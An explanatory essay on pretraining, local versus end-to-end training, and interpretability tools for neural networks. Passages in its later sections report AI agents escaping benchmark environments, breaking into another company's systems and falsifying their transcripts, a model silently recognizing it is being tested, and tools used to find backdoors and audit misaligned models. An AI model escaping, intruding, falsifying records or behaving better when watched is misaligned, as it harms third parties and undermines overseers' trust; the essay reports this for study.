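Pretraining remains common in object detection. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a family of fast detectors trained on a large labelled detection data set for 150 epochs, then fine-tuned on COCO. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision model that learned without labels. A detector with 100 million parameters, trained on top of the frozen model, set a new record on COCO. This result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it shows that features learned without labels can support the best detectors even when labels are plentiful.

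A separate pretraining stage may not always be necessary. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) compares pretraining followed by fine-tuning with joint training, which uses the self-supervised and supervised objectives at the same time. In one comparison with all the COCO labels, joint training took 42 hours, compared with 54 for pretraining and fine-tuning, and had almost the same precision (0.608, compared with 0.612).

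With other kinds of data, the benefit is harder to predict:

- **Galaxy images.** *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) reports that with few labels, a network performed poorly from random weights but well after self-supervised pretraining.
- **Tables of data.** In *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (2026), pretraining improved a classification score with a maximum of 1 by 0.007 with 5% of the labels, a difference that could easily be chance. With 20% of the labels, the pretrained models did slightly worse.
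- **Wrong labels.** *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) finds that self-supervised pretraining on the task's own images keeps helping when many labels are wrong, while ImageNet pretraining then helps little or not at all.

For brain recordings, pretraining helped more when more labels were available, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten pretrained models for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity on the scalp, with the same models trained from scratch. The average gain from pretraining was 0.4% with 2% of the labels and 8.2% with all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning needs enough labels to adapt the pretrained features to a task. It may also matter that EEG data sets are often small, so even the full set has few labels.

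Pretraining can also still help optimization. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) shows that briefly pretraining a transformer on the task's own data can improve its training accuracy. Without pretraining, freezing the attention layers at their random starting weights made little difference on all but one task, so training on labels alone evidently made little use of those layers.

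### How language models brought pretraining back

Language models learn from targets that the text itself provides, an approach that two 2018 models made standard. OpenAI's GPT learned to predict the next token in a collection of books, and Google's BERT learned to fill in hidden tokens. For each labelled task, developers then added a new output layer and fine-tuned the whole network, much as Hinton and Salakhutdinov had done with their stack of RBMs.

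Most large language models now use GPT's objective. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states it as minimizing the average of

−log p(x_(k+1) | x_1, …, x_k)

where x_1 to x_k are the tokens so far and x_(k+1) is the one that actually comes next. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69.

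Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a language model of this type is an explicit probabilistic model, like an RBM. It is much more convenient because it needs only a sum over its vocabulary at each position, rather than an RBM's intractable partition function. Backpropagation can therefore compute the exact gradient for each mini-batch without sampling.

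During training, the model receives the actual earlier tokens as input even where it predicted them wrongly, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls teacher forcing. A transformer can therefore process all positions in a text at once. When it later generates text, it has to build on its own predictions, including any mistakes.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team in Abu Dhabi on six open language models, describes current practice in detail. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and goes through three stages:

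1. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The team generated a large part of this text with other models.
2. Mid-training keeps the same objective for another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and extends the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens.
3. Post-training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, to make five specialized copies of the model. The team merges their weights into one model and fine-tunes it on demonstrations.

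| | Stack of RBMs, 2006 | K2-Horizon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Make each layer's inputs more probable | Make the next token more probable |
| Gradient | Approximated by contrastive divergence | Exact, by backpropagation |
| Data | 60,000 images of digits | About 17 trillion tokens |
| Order of training | One layer at a time | All 61 layers together |
| Fine-tuning | New output layer, one task | Same output layer, many tasks |

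Unlike an RBM stack fine-tuned on labels, a language model is still a generative model after post-training, but post-training changes which text is probable. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites evidence from 2025 that post-training mostly makes a useful answer more likely on the first attempt and adds little new reasoning ability. That finding may not hold for newer models, whose post-training is extensive. Fine-tuning the largest K2-Horizon model on demonstrations alone used 330 billion tokens, though this is only about 2% of the tokens it had already been trained on.

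### Reasons to avoid the backward pass

Some researchers still look for ways to train layers separately. In these local methods, each layer or block of layers has its own loss, and no error signal passes between blocks.

Training layer by layer can save memory, because backpropagation has to keep the activations of every layer until the backward pass reaches it. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), splitting a language model with 400 million parameters into four separately trained blocks cut the peak memory per graphics processor from 29.2 to about 15 gigabytes. However, each block needed its own output layer covering the whole vocabulary, which added 39% to 48% to the training computation.

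Some methods save memory without giving up end-to-end training. *MegaTrain* (2026), a system for training models with over 100 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, stores activations only every few layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Another method updates one block at a time using the whole network's loss, so the optimizer needs to store its running averages for only that block. According to *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), this method is most useful on one processor or a small cluster, and it makes training take longer.

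Hardware is another reason to use local learning rules. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) points out that local rules allow parallel updates and send less data between layers, which may save energy where communication uses a lot of it. The case is stronger for analog chips, which store weights as physical quantities, because backpropagation has to pass errors back through those weights. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (2026) presents a local rule that computes each layer's gradient without reading the weights.

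The third reason is biological. Nobody has found a mechanism by which the brain could carry out backpropagation, so neuroscientists are interested in how well a network can learn without it.

### Greedy training in wide networks

Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, studied when the old order of training, one layer after another, can compete. They trained convolutional networks without labels on CIFAR-10, using a loss called Barlow Twins. The network receives two randomly altered versions of each image, for instance with different crops and colours, and computes a set of features for each. If C_ij is the correlation between feature i of one version and feature j of the other, the loss is

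Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_(i≠j) C_ij²

The first sum makes each feature agree across the two versions, and the second keeps different features from duplicating each other. In greedy training, each layer was trained with a temporary output network and its own Barlow Twins loss, then frozen. Each layer of the four-layer network trained for 250 epochs, while the end-to-end network trained for 1,000.

To measure the quality of the features, Mansur and Zylberberg compared each test image with all the training images and classified it by a vote among the 200 most similar. The table shows the final accuracy of the four-layer network as every layer gets wider.

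| Width | End-to-end | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 55.4% | 50.4% |
| 1 (32 to 256 channels per layer) | 67.7% | 63.6% |
| 4 times | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| 8 times | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| 16 times | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| 32 times | 75.4% | 78.3% |

Greedy training was more accurate than end-to-end training at the greatest width in all three runs with different random seeds. Part of the reversal came from the end-to-end network getting worse. In one run it peaked at 77.4% after 260 epochs and then declined. Gradually lowering the learning rate raised its final accuracy to 77.1%, still 1.2 points below greedy training. Widening an eight-layer network by a factor of 16 raised greedy accuracy by 12.0 points and end-to-end accuracy by only 0.1, but end-to-end training stayed slightly ahead.

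A wide layer has more room to keep information that later layers need, which may explain why width helps greedy training more. It does not explain why greedy training produced features that were better for telling the classes apart, because at the greatest width the end-to-end network had the lower Barlow Twins loss, the measure used in training. The result is therefore as much evidence about this loss as about backpropagation.

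On CIFAR-100, greedy training again did better than end-to-end training at the greatest width. With a different self-supervised loss, SimCLR, end-to-end training stayed slightly ahead. Both tests used a single seed.

Widening the network as a remedy also requires many more weights. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the widest four-layer network has about 400 million, compared with 0.4 million at the base width. An accuracy of 78% on CIFAR-10 is low for a network of that size, even one trained without labels. It is unknown whether the effect holds in networks with residual connections or dozens of layers.

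### The forward-forward algorithm

The forward-forward algorithm, which Hinton proposed in 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass (*The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, 2025). One pass uses positive data, such as an image of a 7 with the label 7 written into its first ten pixels. The other uses negative data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer learns to have high "goodness" on positive data and low on negative data.

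Goodness, G, is usually the sum of a layer's squared activations. With a threshold θ, the layer's loss is −log σ(G − θ) for a positive example and −log σ(θ − G) for a negative one. If the activations are 2, 1 and 0 and the threshold is 3, the goodness is 5, and the loss is 0.13 for a positive example and 2.13 for a negative one. To reduce the loss on a negative example, the layer has to become less active.

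Contrastive divergence makes a similar comparison, but it uses the RBM's own reconstructions as negative examples, whereas here the researcher has to supply them.

*Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) reports that the original Forward-Forward algorithm reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 35 points below convolutional networks trained by backpropagation. The paper's improved version reaches 91.8%, but only 49.4% on ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes. The method in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reaches 71.6% on ImageNet-100 with a deeper network, so the lower score is not a general limit for local training. For comparison, a network trained by backpropagation without labels reached 75.6% with only a simple classifier added on top.

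Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, offer two explanations for the gap. First, each layer has to adapt to inputs that keep changing because the layers below it are learning at the same time. Second, deeper layers tend to represent different inputs more and more alike, and a local loss does little to restore the differences. Backpropagation does more to restore them, because two inputs that need different answers produce different error signals. The proofs rest on strong assumptions, such as weights that stay close to their starting values, so the experiments are more persuasive.

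In one experiment, researchers divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks and let gradients flow within each block but not between them. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forward-forward, 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% |
| Forward-forward, 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1% |
| Forward-forward, 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6% |
| Forward-forward, 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2% |
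| Forward-forward, 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2% |
| Forward-forward, 1 block of 12 | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% |

Letting gradients flow through all 12 layers closed 26 points of the 33-point gap between the strictly local version and ordinary backpropagation. The remaining seven points come from other differences, most likely the goodness objective.

Local methods fall further behind backpropagation as language models grow. Wu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With 7 million parameters, perplexity was 138 for backpropagation, 166 for a local method in which every layer predicts the next token, and 516 for forward-forward. With 124 million parameters, the figures were 28, 42 and 258. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the 124-million-parameter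 model.

### A short decision guide

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Few labels or little computing power, and a pretrained model for similar data exists | Fine-tune that model |
| Few labels, many unlabelled examples, no suitable model | Self-supervised pretraining of all layers together, then fine-tuning |
| Many labels and plenty of computing power | Random weights, strong augmentation and long training, with a fine-tuned model for comparison |
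| Many labels and further unlabelled examples | Self-training |
| Too little memory for end-to-end training | Recompute activations, or update one block at a time with the overall loss |
| Hardware that cannot run a backward pass | A local loss based on labels, with wide layers and few blocks |

The number of labels at which pretraining stops helping varies by dataset. For detectors on COCO it was between 3,500 and 10,000 images, but on PASCAL VOC pretraining still helped with 15,000. A direct test is to train from both random and pretrained weights on a tenth, a third and all of the labels, tuning the settings separately for each starting point. Training from random weights should continue until the score on held-out data stops rising, because a short run makes pretraining look better than it is. If the two scores converge before all the labels are in use, more pretraining is unlikely to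 help. If pretraining still gives a better score with all the labels, collecting more unlabelled data may be worthwhile. In the EEG study, increasing the pretraining data from 600 to 30,000 hours improved average performance by 4 to 7 points.

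## Checking what a trained network has learned and how far to trust it

A test score measures the share of a particular set of examples that a network gets right. It gives little information about how the network reaches its answers or how it handles inputs unlike those examples. The DBN of 2006 could generate images, which gave researchers a direct way to see what it had learned. Classifiers trained only on labels cannot generate images, so researchers have had to develop other checks.

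### Generating images from the network

Hinton and colleagues wrote that with a full generative model "it is easy to look into its mind". To see what the DBN had learned about one digit, they used this procedure:

1. Turn on the label unit for that digit and keep it on.
2. Run 1,000 iterations of alternating Gibbs sampling between the 2,000 top units and the layer below them, which includes the label units.
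3. Pass the result down through the lower layers once and display it as an image.

In a variation, they started from an image of random black and white pixels, passed it up to the top layers, and displayed the state of those layers as an image every 20 iterations. Each row of ten images shows the internal state developing from noise with one label held fixed. They insisted that they meant the word "mind" literally. In their view, a mental state is the state of a hypothetical world in which the internal representation would be an accurate perception, and the generated image shows that world.

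The generated images show which shapes the network treats as typical of a label and how much those shapes vary. If every generated 7 had a crossbar, for example, the network would have failed to learn the plain 7 that many people write.

However, a small set of good samples can hide serious faults. If 5% of the model's probability for a digit lies on meaningless patterns, ten samples will include none of these patterns 60% of the time. Computing the likelihood of held-out images would be a more thorough check, but the partition function makes that very hard.

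Convincing samples also do not explain why the network assigned a particular label to an image. Generation starts from a label and produces a typical image, while classification starts from one particular image and compares ten labels. Samples of typical digits therefore do not explain why the DBN misclassified 125 of the test digits, or why, for another 49 that it classified correctly, the second most probable label was less than 0.3 behind the first in probability.

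After a network is fine-tuned on labels by backpropagation, it can no longer be interpreted as a generative model. Images generated with the old downward weights show what the network had learned before fine-tuning, which may differ from what the classifier now uses.

### Pictures of single units

Erhan and colleagues looked at individual hidden units instead, in networks trained on InfiniteMNIST. A unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so they displayed its weights as an image. Units higher up have no weights on pixels. For these they used activation maximization, which searches for the input x that gives the unit its highest activation h:

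x* = argmax h(x), with the size of x limited

The search starts from a random image. With the weights fixed, backpropagation computes how h changes with each pixel, and the program adjusts the pixels in the direction that raises h. It then scales the image back to the permitted size and repeats. Without the size limit, it could raise h just by making the pixel values larger. For a first-layer unit, the best image of a given size is proportional to the unit's weights, so both methods produce the same picture.

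In the pretrained network, first-layer units responded to strokes, second-layer units to parts of digits and third-layer units to whole digits. After 7.5 million updates on labelled images, pictures of what the units responded to looked almost the same, with the first layer changing least and the third layer most. In a network without pretraining, the first layer also had localized features, but the second and third layers were harder to interpret.

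These pictures fit the idea that a pretrained network stays in its basin during fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that end-to-end training produces unreadable features. Erhan and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, and their network without pretraining started from the small random weights later found unsuitable for deep networks, so its upper layers may have been badly trained. Fine-tuning also adjusted all the layers of the pretrained network together, yet its features stayed readable.

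### Why a readable picture is weak evidence

Activation maximization found its target reliably, since nearly every random start led to the same image. But Erhan and colleagues warned that a single image does not show all the patterns that activate a unit.

Suppose a unit computes 3 × max(0, u·x) + 2.9 × max(0, −u·x), where x is the input image and u is the image of a light stroke on a dark background, scaled to length 1. Among inputs of length 1, u activates the unit most, with a value of 3. The reverse image, a dark stroke on a light background, gives 2.9, but a picture of the input that most activates the unit doesn't show this. The picture also doesn't show how much the unit affects the network's output, which is very little if its outgoing weights are near zero.

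Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, raised a more basic doubt about whether individual units are especially meaningful. They found, as others had, that the held-out images that most activated a given unit shared recognizable properties, such as a round stroke at the bottom. But the images that most activated a random direction, meaning a random weighted sum of all the units in a layer, looked just as closely related. The result held both in a convolutional network for MNIST and in AlexNet.

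One plausible reason is that a trained network gives similar images similar activations, so the images that score highest in almost any direction will resemble one another. A unit with a coherent set of top images may be no more meaningful than a random mixture of units, so researchers should compare it with random directions before making claims about its role.

### What training on labels leaves undetermined

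An RBM or autoencoder layer has to keep most of the information in its input, but the features in a network trained only on labels just have to lower the loss at the output. With ten equally common digits, each label carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of information. The 60,000 MNIST training labels together carry about 200,000 bits, while the DBN had 1.7 million weights, so very different sets of features can fit the same labels.

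Some of those features are shortcuts, which predict the label in the available data for the wrong reason. Suppose that 99% of the cow photographs in a data set show grass and 99% of the camel photographs show sand. A network that uses only the ground classifies 99% of them correctly. It does equally well on test photographs from the same source, but it misclassifies a cow on a beach.

Szegedy and colleagues found a more surprising kind of failure. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network give a chosen wrong label l. The search minimized

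c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, and tried different values of c to find the smallest change that worked. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. They always found one very close to the original, for every image they tried in every network they studied. In AlexNet, changes too small to see turned a random selection of correctly classified photographs into "ostriches".

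For MNIST, they measured how large the average distortion per pixel had to be to bring a network's accuracy on the training images down to zero:

| Network | Test error | Distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, very strong weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Linear classifier, weak penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
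| Autoencoder layer with a classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Random noise about 16 times as strong as these distortions made the digits hard for people to read, but half of them were still classified correctly. Examples made for the network with 200 units per layer also caused a 20% error rate in the network with 100, where stronger random noise caused no errors. Examples also transferred to networks trained on entirely different images, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

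The results of Szegedy and colleagues don't support blaming labels for the networks' unexpected behavior, although they suggested that it arises because backpropagation discovers the computation automatically from labels. They trained the autoencoder layer in the table without labels and did not fine-tune it, yet distortions only about a third to a half larger than those for the two-layer networks fooled it. A much larger network, trained without labels on ten million YouTube images, also failed after they put a car detector on top of it.

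Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is that networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear sum, many small changes can add up to a large one. For example, a unit might have 784 inputs with weights of 0.5 or −0.5. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total adds 784 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 3.9 to the unit's total input, enough to move a sigmoid from 0.12 to 0.87. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical effect is only 0.14. This explanation fits the table, where linear classifiers with a weak penalty were about as easy to fool as the deeper networks.

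Training on adversarial examples can reduce test error somewhat. Szegedy and colleagues kept mixing new ones into a small network's training data and brought its test error on MNIST below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a weight penalty alone and about 1.3% with dropout. They saw an improvement only when they also made adversarial examples for the hidden layers.

### Generative models and unfamiliar data

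*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested whether generative models give low likelihoods to inputs unlike their training data. Models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. The models tested included Glow, which can compute likelihoods exactly because it doesn't have the intractable partition function of an RBM. The paper concludes that likelihoods alone cannot identify inputs like the training data.

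A toy model shows how unfamiliar images can receive a higher likelihood than training images. Suppose the model describes each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which matches its training images. If unfamiliar images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, their numbers tend to lie closer to the peak of the curve. Their log-likelihood is higher by 0.375 per number on average, or 1,152 per image, only because they have less contrast.

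The 2018 paper likewise suggests that its models captured low-level statistics of images rather than their content. It also notes that other measures and changes to training can make generative models better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The problem is therefore the use of raw likelihood to detect such inputs, and researchers who gave up generative models did not lose an existing, reliable detection method.

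### Held-out and shifted test data

Testing on held-out data remains the most basic check. It gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate on new inputs, provided that they come from the same source as the test data and that nobody has used the test set to choose the network. It cannot rule out rare failures. If a network makes no serious error in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a serious error, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 300 failures in a million uses. Adversarial examples are even harder to find this way, because random sampling almost never produces them.

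Shifted test data differ from the training data in some deliberate way. To detect the shortcut in the animal example, a tester would collect images of cows on sand and camels on grass. A large drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the network relies on the background. If accuracy stays high, the tester has ruled out only that shortcut.

Testing a language model can itself introduce a distribution shift. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found cases where it indicated that the model was being tested but the output did not mention this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports the finding and supports it with independent methods. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a good score overstates how well it will behave in use.

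### Probes and lenses

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's hidden activations as input and predicts a property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher freezes the network and trains only the probe. A linear probe computes σ(w·h + b) from a layer's activations h. If it predicts accurately on new examples, the layer contains information about the property in a form that a linear classifier can read.

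A probe may recover information from a network's activations that the network does not use. For example, the activations of an image classifier may reveal the time of day because lighting affects many pixels, even if the time of day has no influence on the label. A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the property in its training examples, so, like the network, it needs to be tested on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. A large nonlinear probe may compute the property itself instead of finding it already represented in the activations.

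Lenses read a middle layer without labels for each property. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is computed by estimating how small changes in a middle layer would affect the model's later activity, then averaging these effects over many positions in many texts. This gives a single linear map that turns activations into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, J++, divides the activations into clusters, gives little or no weight to clusters that produce poor readings, and filters out spurious words.

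In preliminary tests, J++ brought out intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. The result also means that some of the original lens's words were artifacts of the method, so a plausible list of words is not enough to show that a lens's output is an accurate reading of the layer.

### Interventions on internal activity

In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations and record what happens to the output, which can show that a unit or direction has an effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off neurons (the usual word for hidden units in language models) or moved the neurons' outputs to other layers.

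One neuron in a Llama model raised the probability of the word "John" for two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Examining the neuron's effect on the model's output revealed this role. An earlier automated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

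This kind of redundancy makes it easy to misread an intervention. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the score of the correct answer, and the best wrong answer has a score of 3. Switching off any one neuron lowers the correct answer's score from 6 to 4, which is still the highest. A researcher who switched off one neuron at a time and checked only whether the answer changed would conclude that none of them mattered, yet switching off any two lowers the score to 2 and makes the answer wrong. It is therefore better to measure the change in the score and to test neurons in groups as well.

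The opposite mistake is also possible. Setting a neuron to zero or to a very high value can put the network into a state that no real input produces. The output may then change because the state is abnormal, not because the neuron normally does what the researcher supposed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers came to believe that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, an idea known as superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each neuron then responds to more than one concept, so neither is easy to interpret alone.

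A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It is a second network, trained to reproduce the activations x of the first through a code f that is usually much longer than x but mostly zero. A common loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes active features. In the example, a code with three ReLU features, one for each direction, would solve the problem. For the activation (1, 0), the features receive total inputs of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the right one is active.

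If the first two concepts occur together, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). Both features then have the value 0.5, half of what each has when its concept occurs alone. The code still shows which concepts are present but understates their strength. In real sparse autoencoders, the features also depend on the code length and penalty that the researcher chooses. A longer code may split one concept into several features. Anything missing from the reconstruction is also missing from the analysis, even if the original network uses it.

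A sparse autoencoder can suggest a list of features, but other methods have to confirm what the features mean. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to write texts that activate a given direction in another model. These texts activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features that Feng had held out of training. Most of these features therefore respond to texts that people can read and check, though this alone does not show that the model uses the features.

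### Translating activity into text

Language models often write out their reasoning, but internal checks are still needed because the written record can be falsified. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had to rely mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, which the agents had looked for ways to falsify. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

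Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to describe the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 directly. Each autoencoder consists of two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both copies are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate reconstruction.

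The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. For instance, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from context. In another test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and agents using the method did better than those using other tools.

The training does not reward descriptions for being true. A false detail in a description does not make the reconstruction worse if the second model does not use it. As with an RBM, a low reconstruction error does not prove that the model behind it is right, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

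Feng's text-writing model is easier to check. It is a version of activation maximization that produces text instead of images. The training reward is the cosine similarity between the chosen direction d and the activation a that the text causes:

cos(a, d) = (a·d) / (‖a‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Anyone can run the text through the original model and measure this value. The texts matched new activations better than a natural language autoencoder's descriptions or the results of a search through existing texts. They also revealed the behaviour of planted backdoors more often than the search did. But the old weakness of activation maximization remains, since a few strong examples show neither everything that activates a direction nor how the direction affects the output.

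### How much the tools can be trusted

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team no longer puts most of its effort into a complete account of a network's mechanisms and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is the need to investigate cases in which models attacked real computer systems.

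Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that translate a network's activity into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes that team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress.

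Positive and negative findings from these tools deserve different weight. Researchers can try to confirm a hidden behaviour that a tool points to by testing the model or intervening on its activity, but when a tool finds nothing, the behaviour may be absent or the tool may have missed it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

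### Where the opacity comes from

One view is that end-to-end training makes a network harder to interpret. A layer trained separately has its own objective, which gives a researcher some idea of what it should contain. In a network trained end to end, each layer only has to be useful to the layers above it. The pictures by Erhan and colleagues are the best evidence for this view among the early experiments. However, both of their networks ended with the same kind of training on labels, so the difference they found came from the starting weights.

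The other view is that today's networks are hard to understand because they are large and their tasks are difficult. A network for MNIST only has to separate ten digits, so its hidden units have few things to represent. Henry quotes the DeepMind team's judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. On this view, a stack of RBMs with billions of weights would be just as hard to understand. That is plausible, since even with the DBN of 2006, nobody could explain why it chose a particular label by looking at the digits it generated.

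In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes both explanations. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier helped establish the idea of superposition, which he now thinks was mostly a misreading. His main example is InceptionV1, an image network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had seemed interpretable. He blames weak tools and flaws in the design of the network's later layers. After ordinary improvements to the design, with size and training data unchanged, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable.

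In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. He estimates that about 90% of the cases he examined had one main function and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed step by step. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself".

If Cammarata is right, neither end-to-end training nor size makes individual neurons unreadable. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Another objection to judgements of this kind is that random directions can look meaningful. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), partly answers this objection by comparing neurons with random directions and testing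 whether written descriptions predict when a neuron will fire.

Understanding each neuron would not be enough to understand the whole network. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that even a single fact can depend on many neurons, each of which makes sense by itself. A model's size may therefore still make its behaviour hard to understand, even if it doesn't prevent us from labelling the model's parts.

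To separate the explanations, researchers could train networks of the same design and size on the same data, some layer by layer and some end to end, and repeat this at several sizes. The wide convolutional networks of Mansur and Zylberberg would be a convenient starting point. Judges who did not know how each network was trained could then rate its neurons alongside random directions and predict the effect of switching off groups of neurons.
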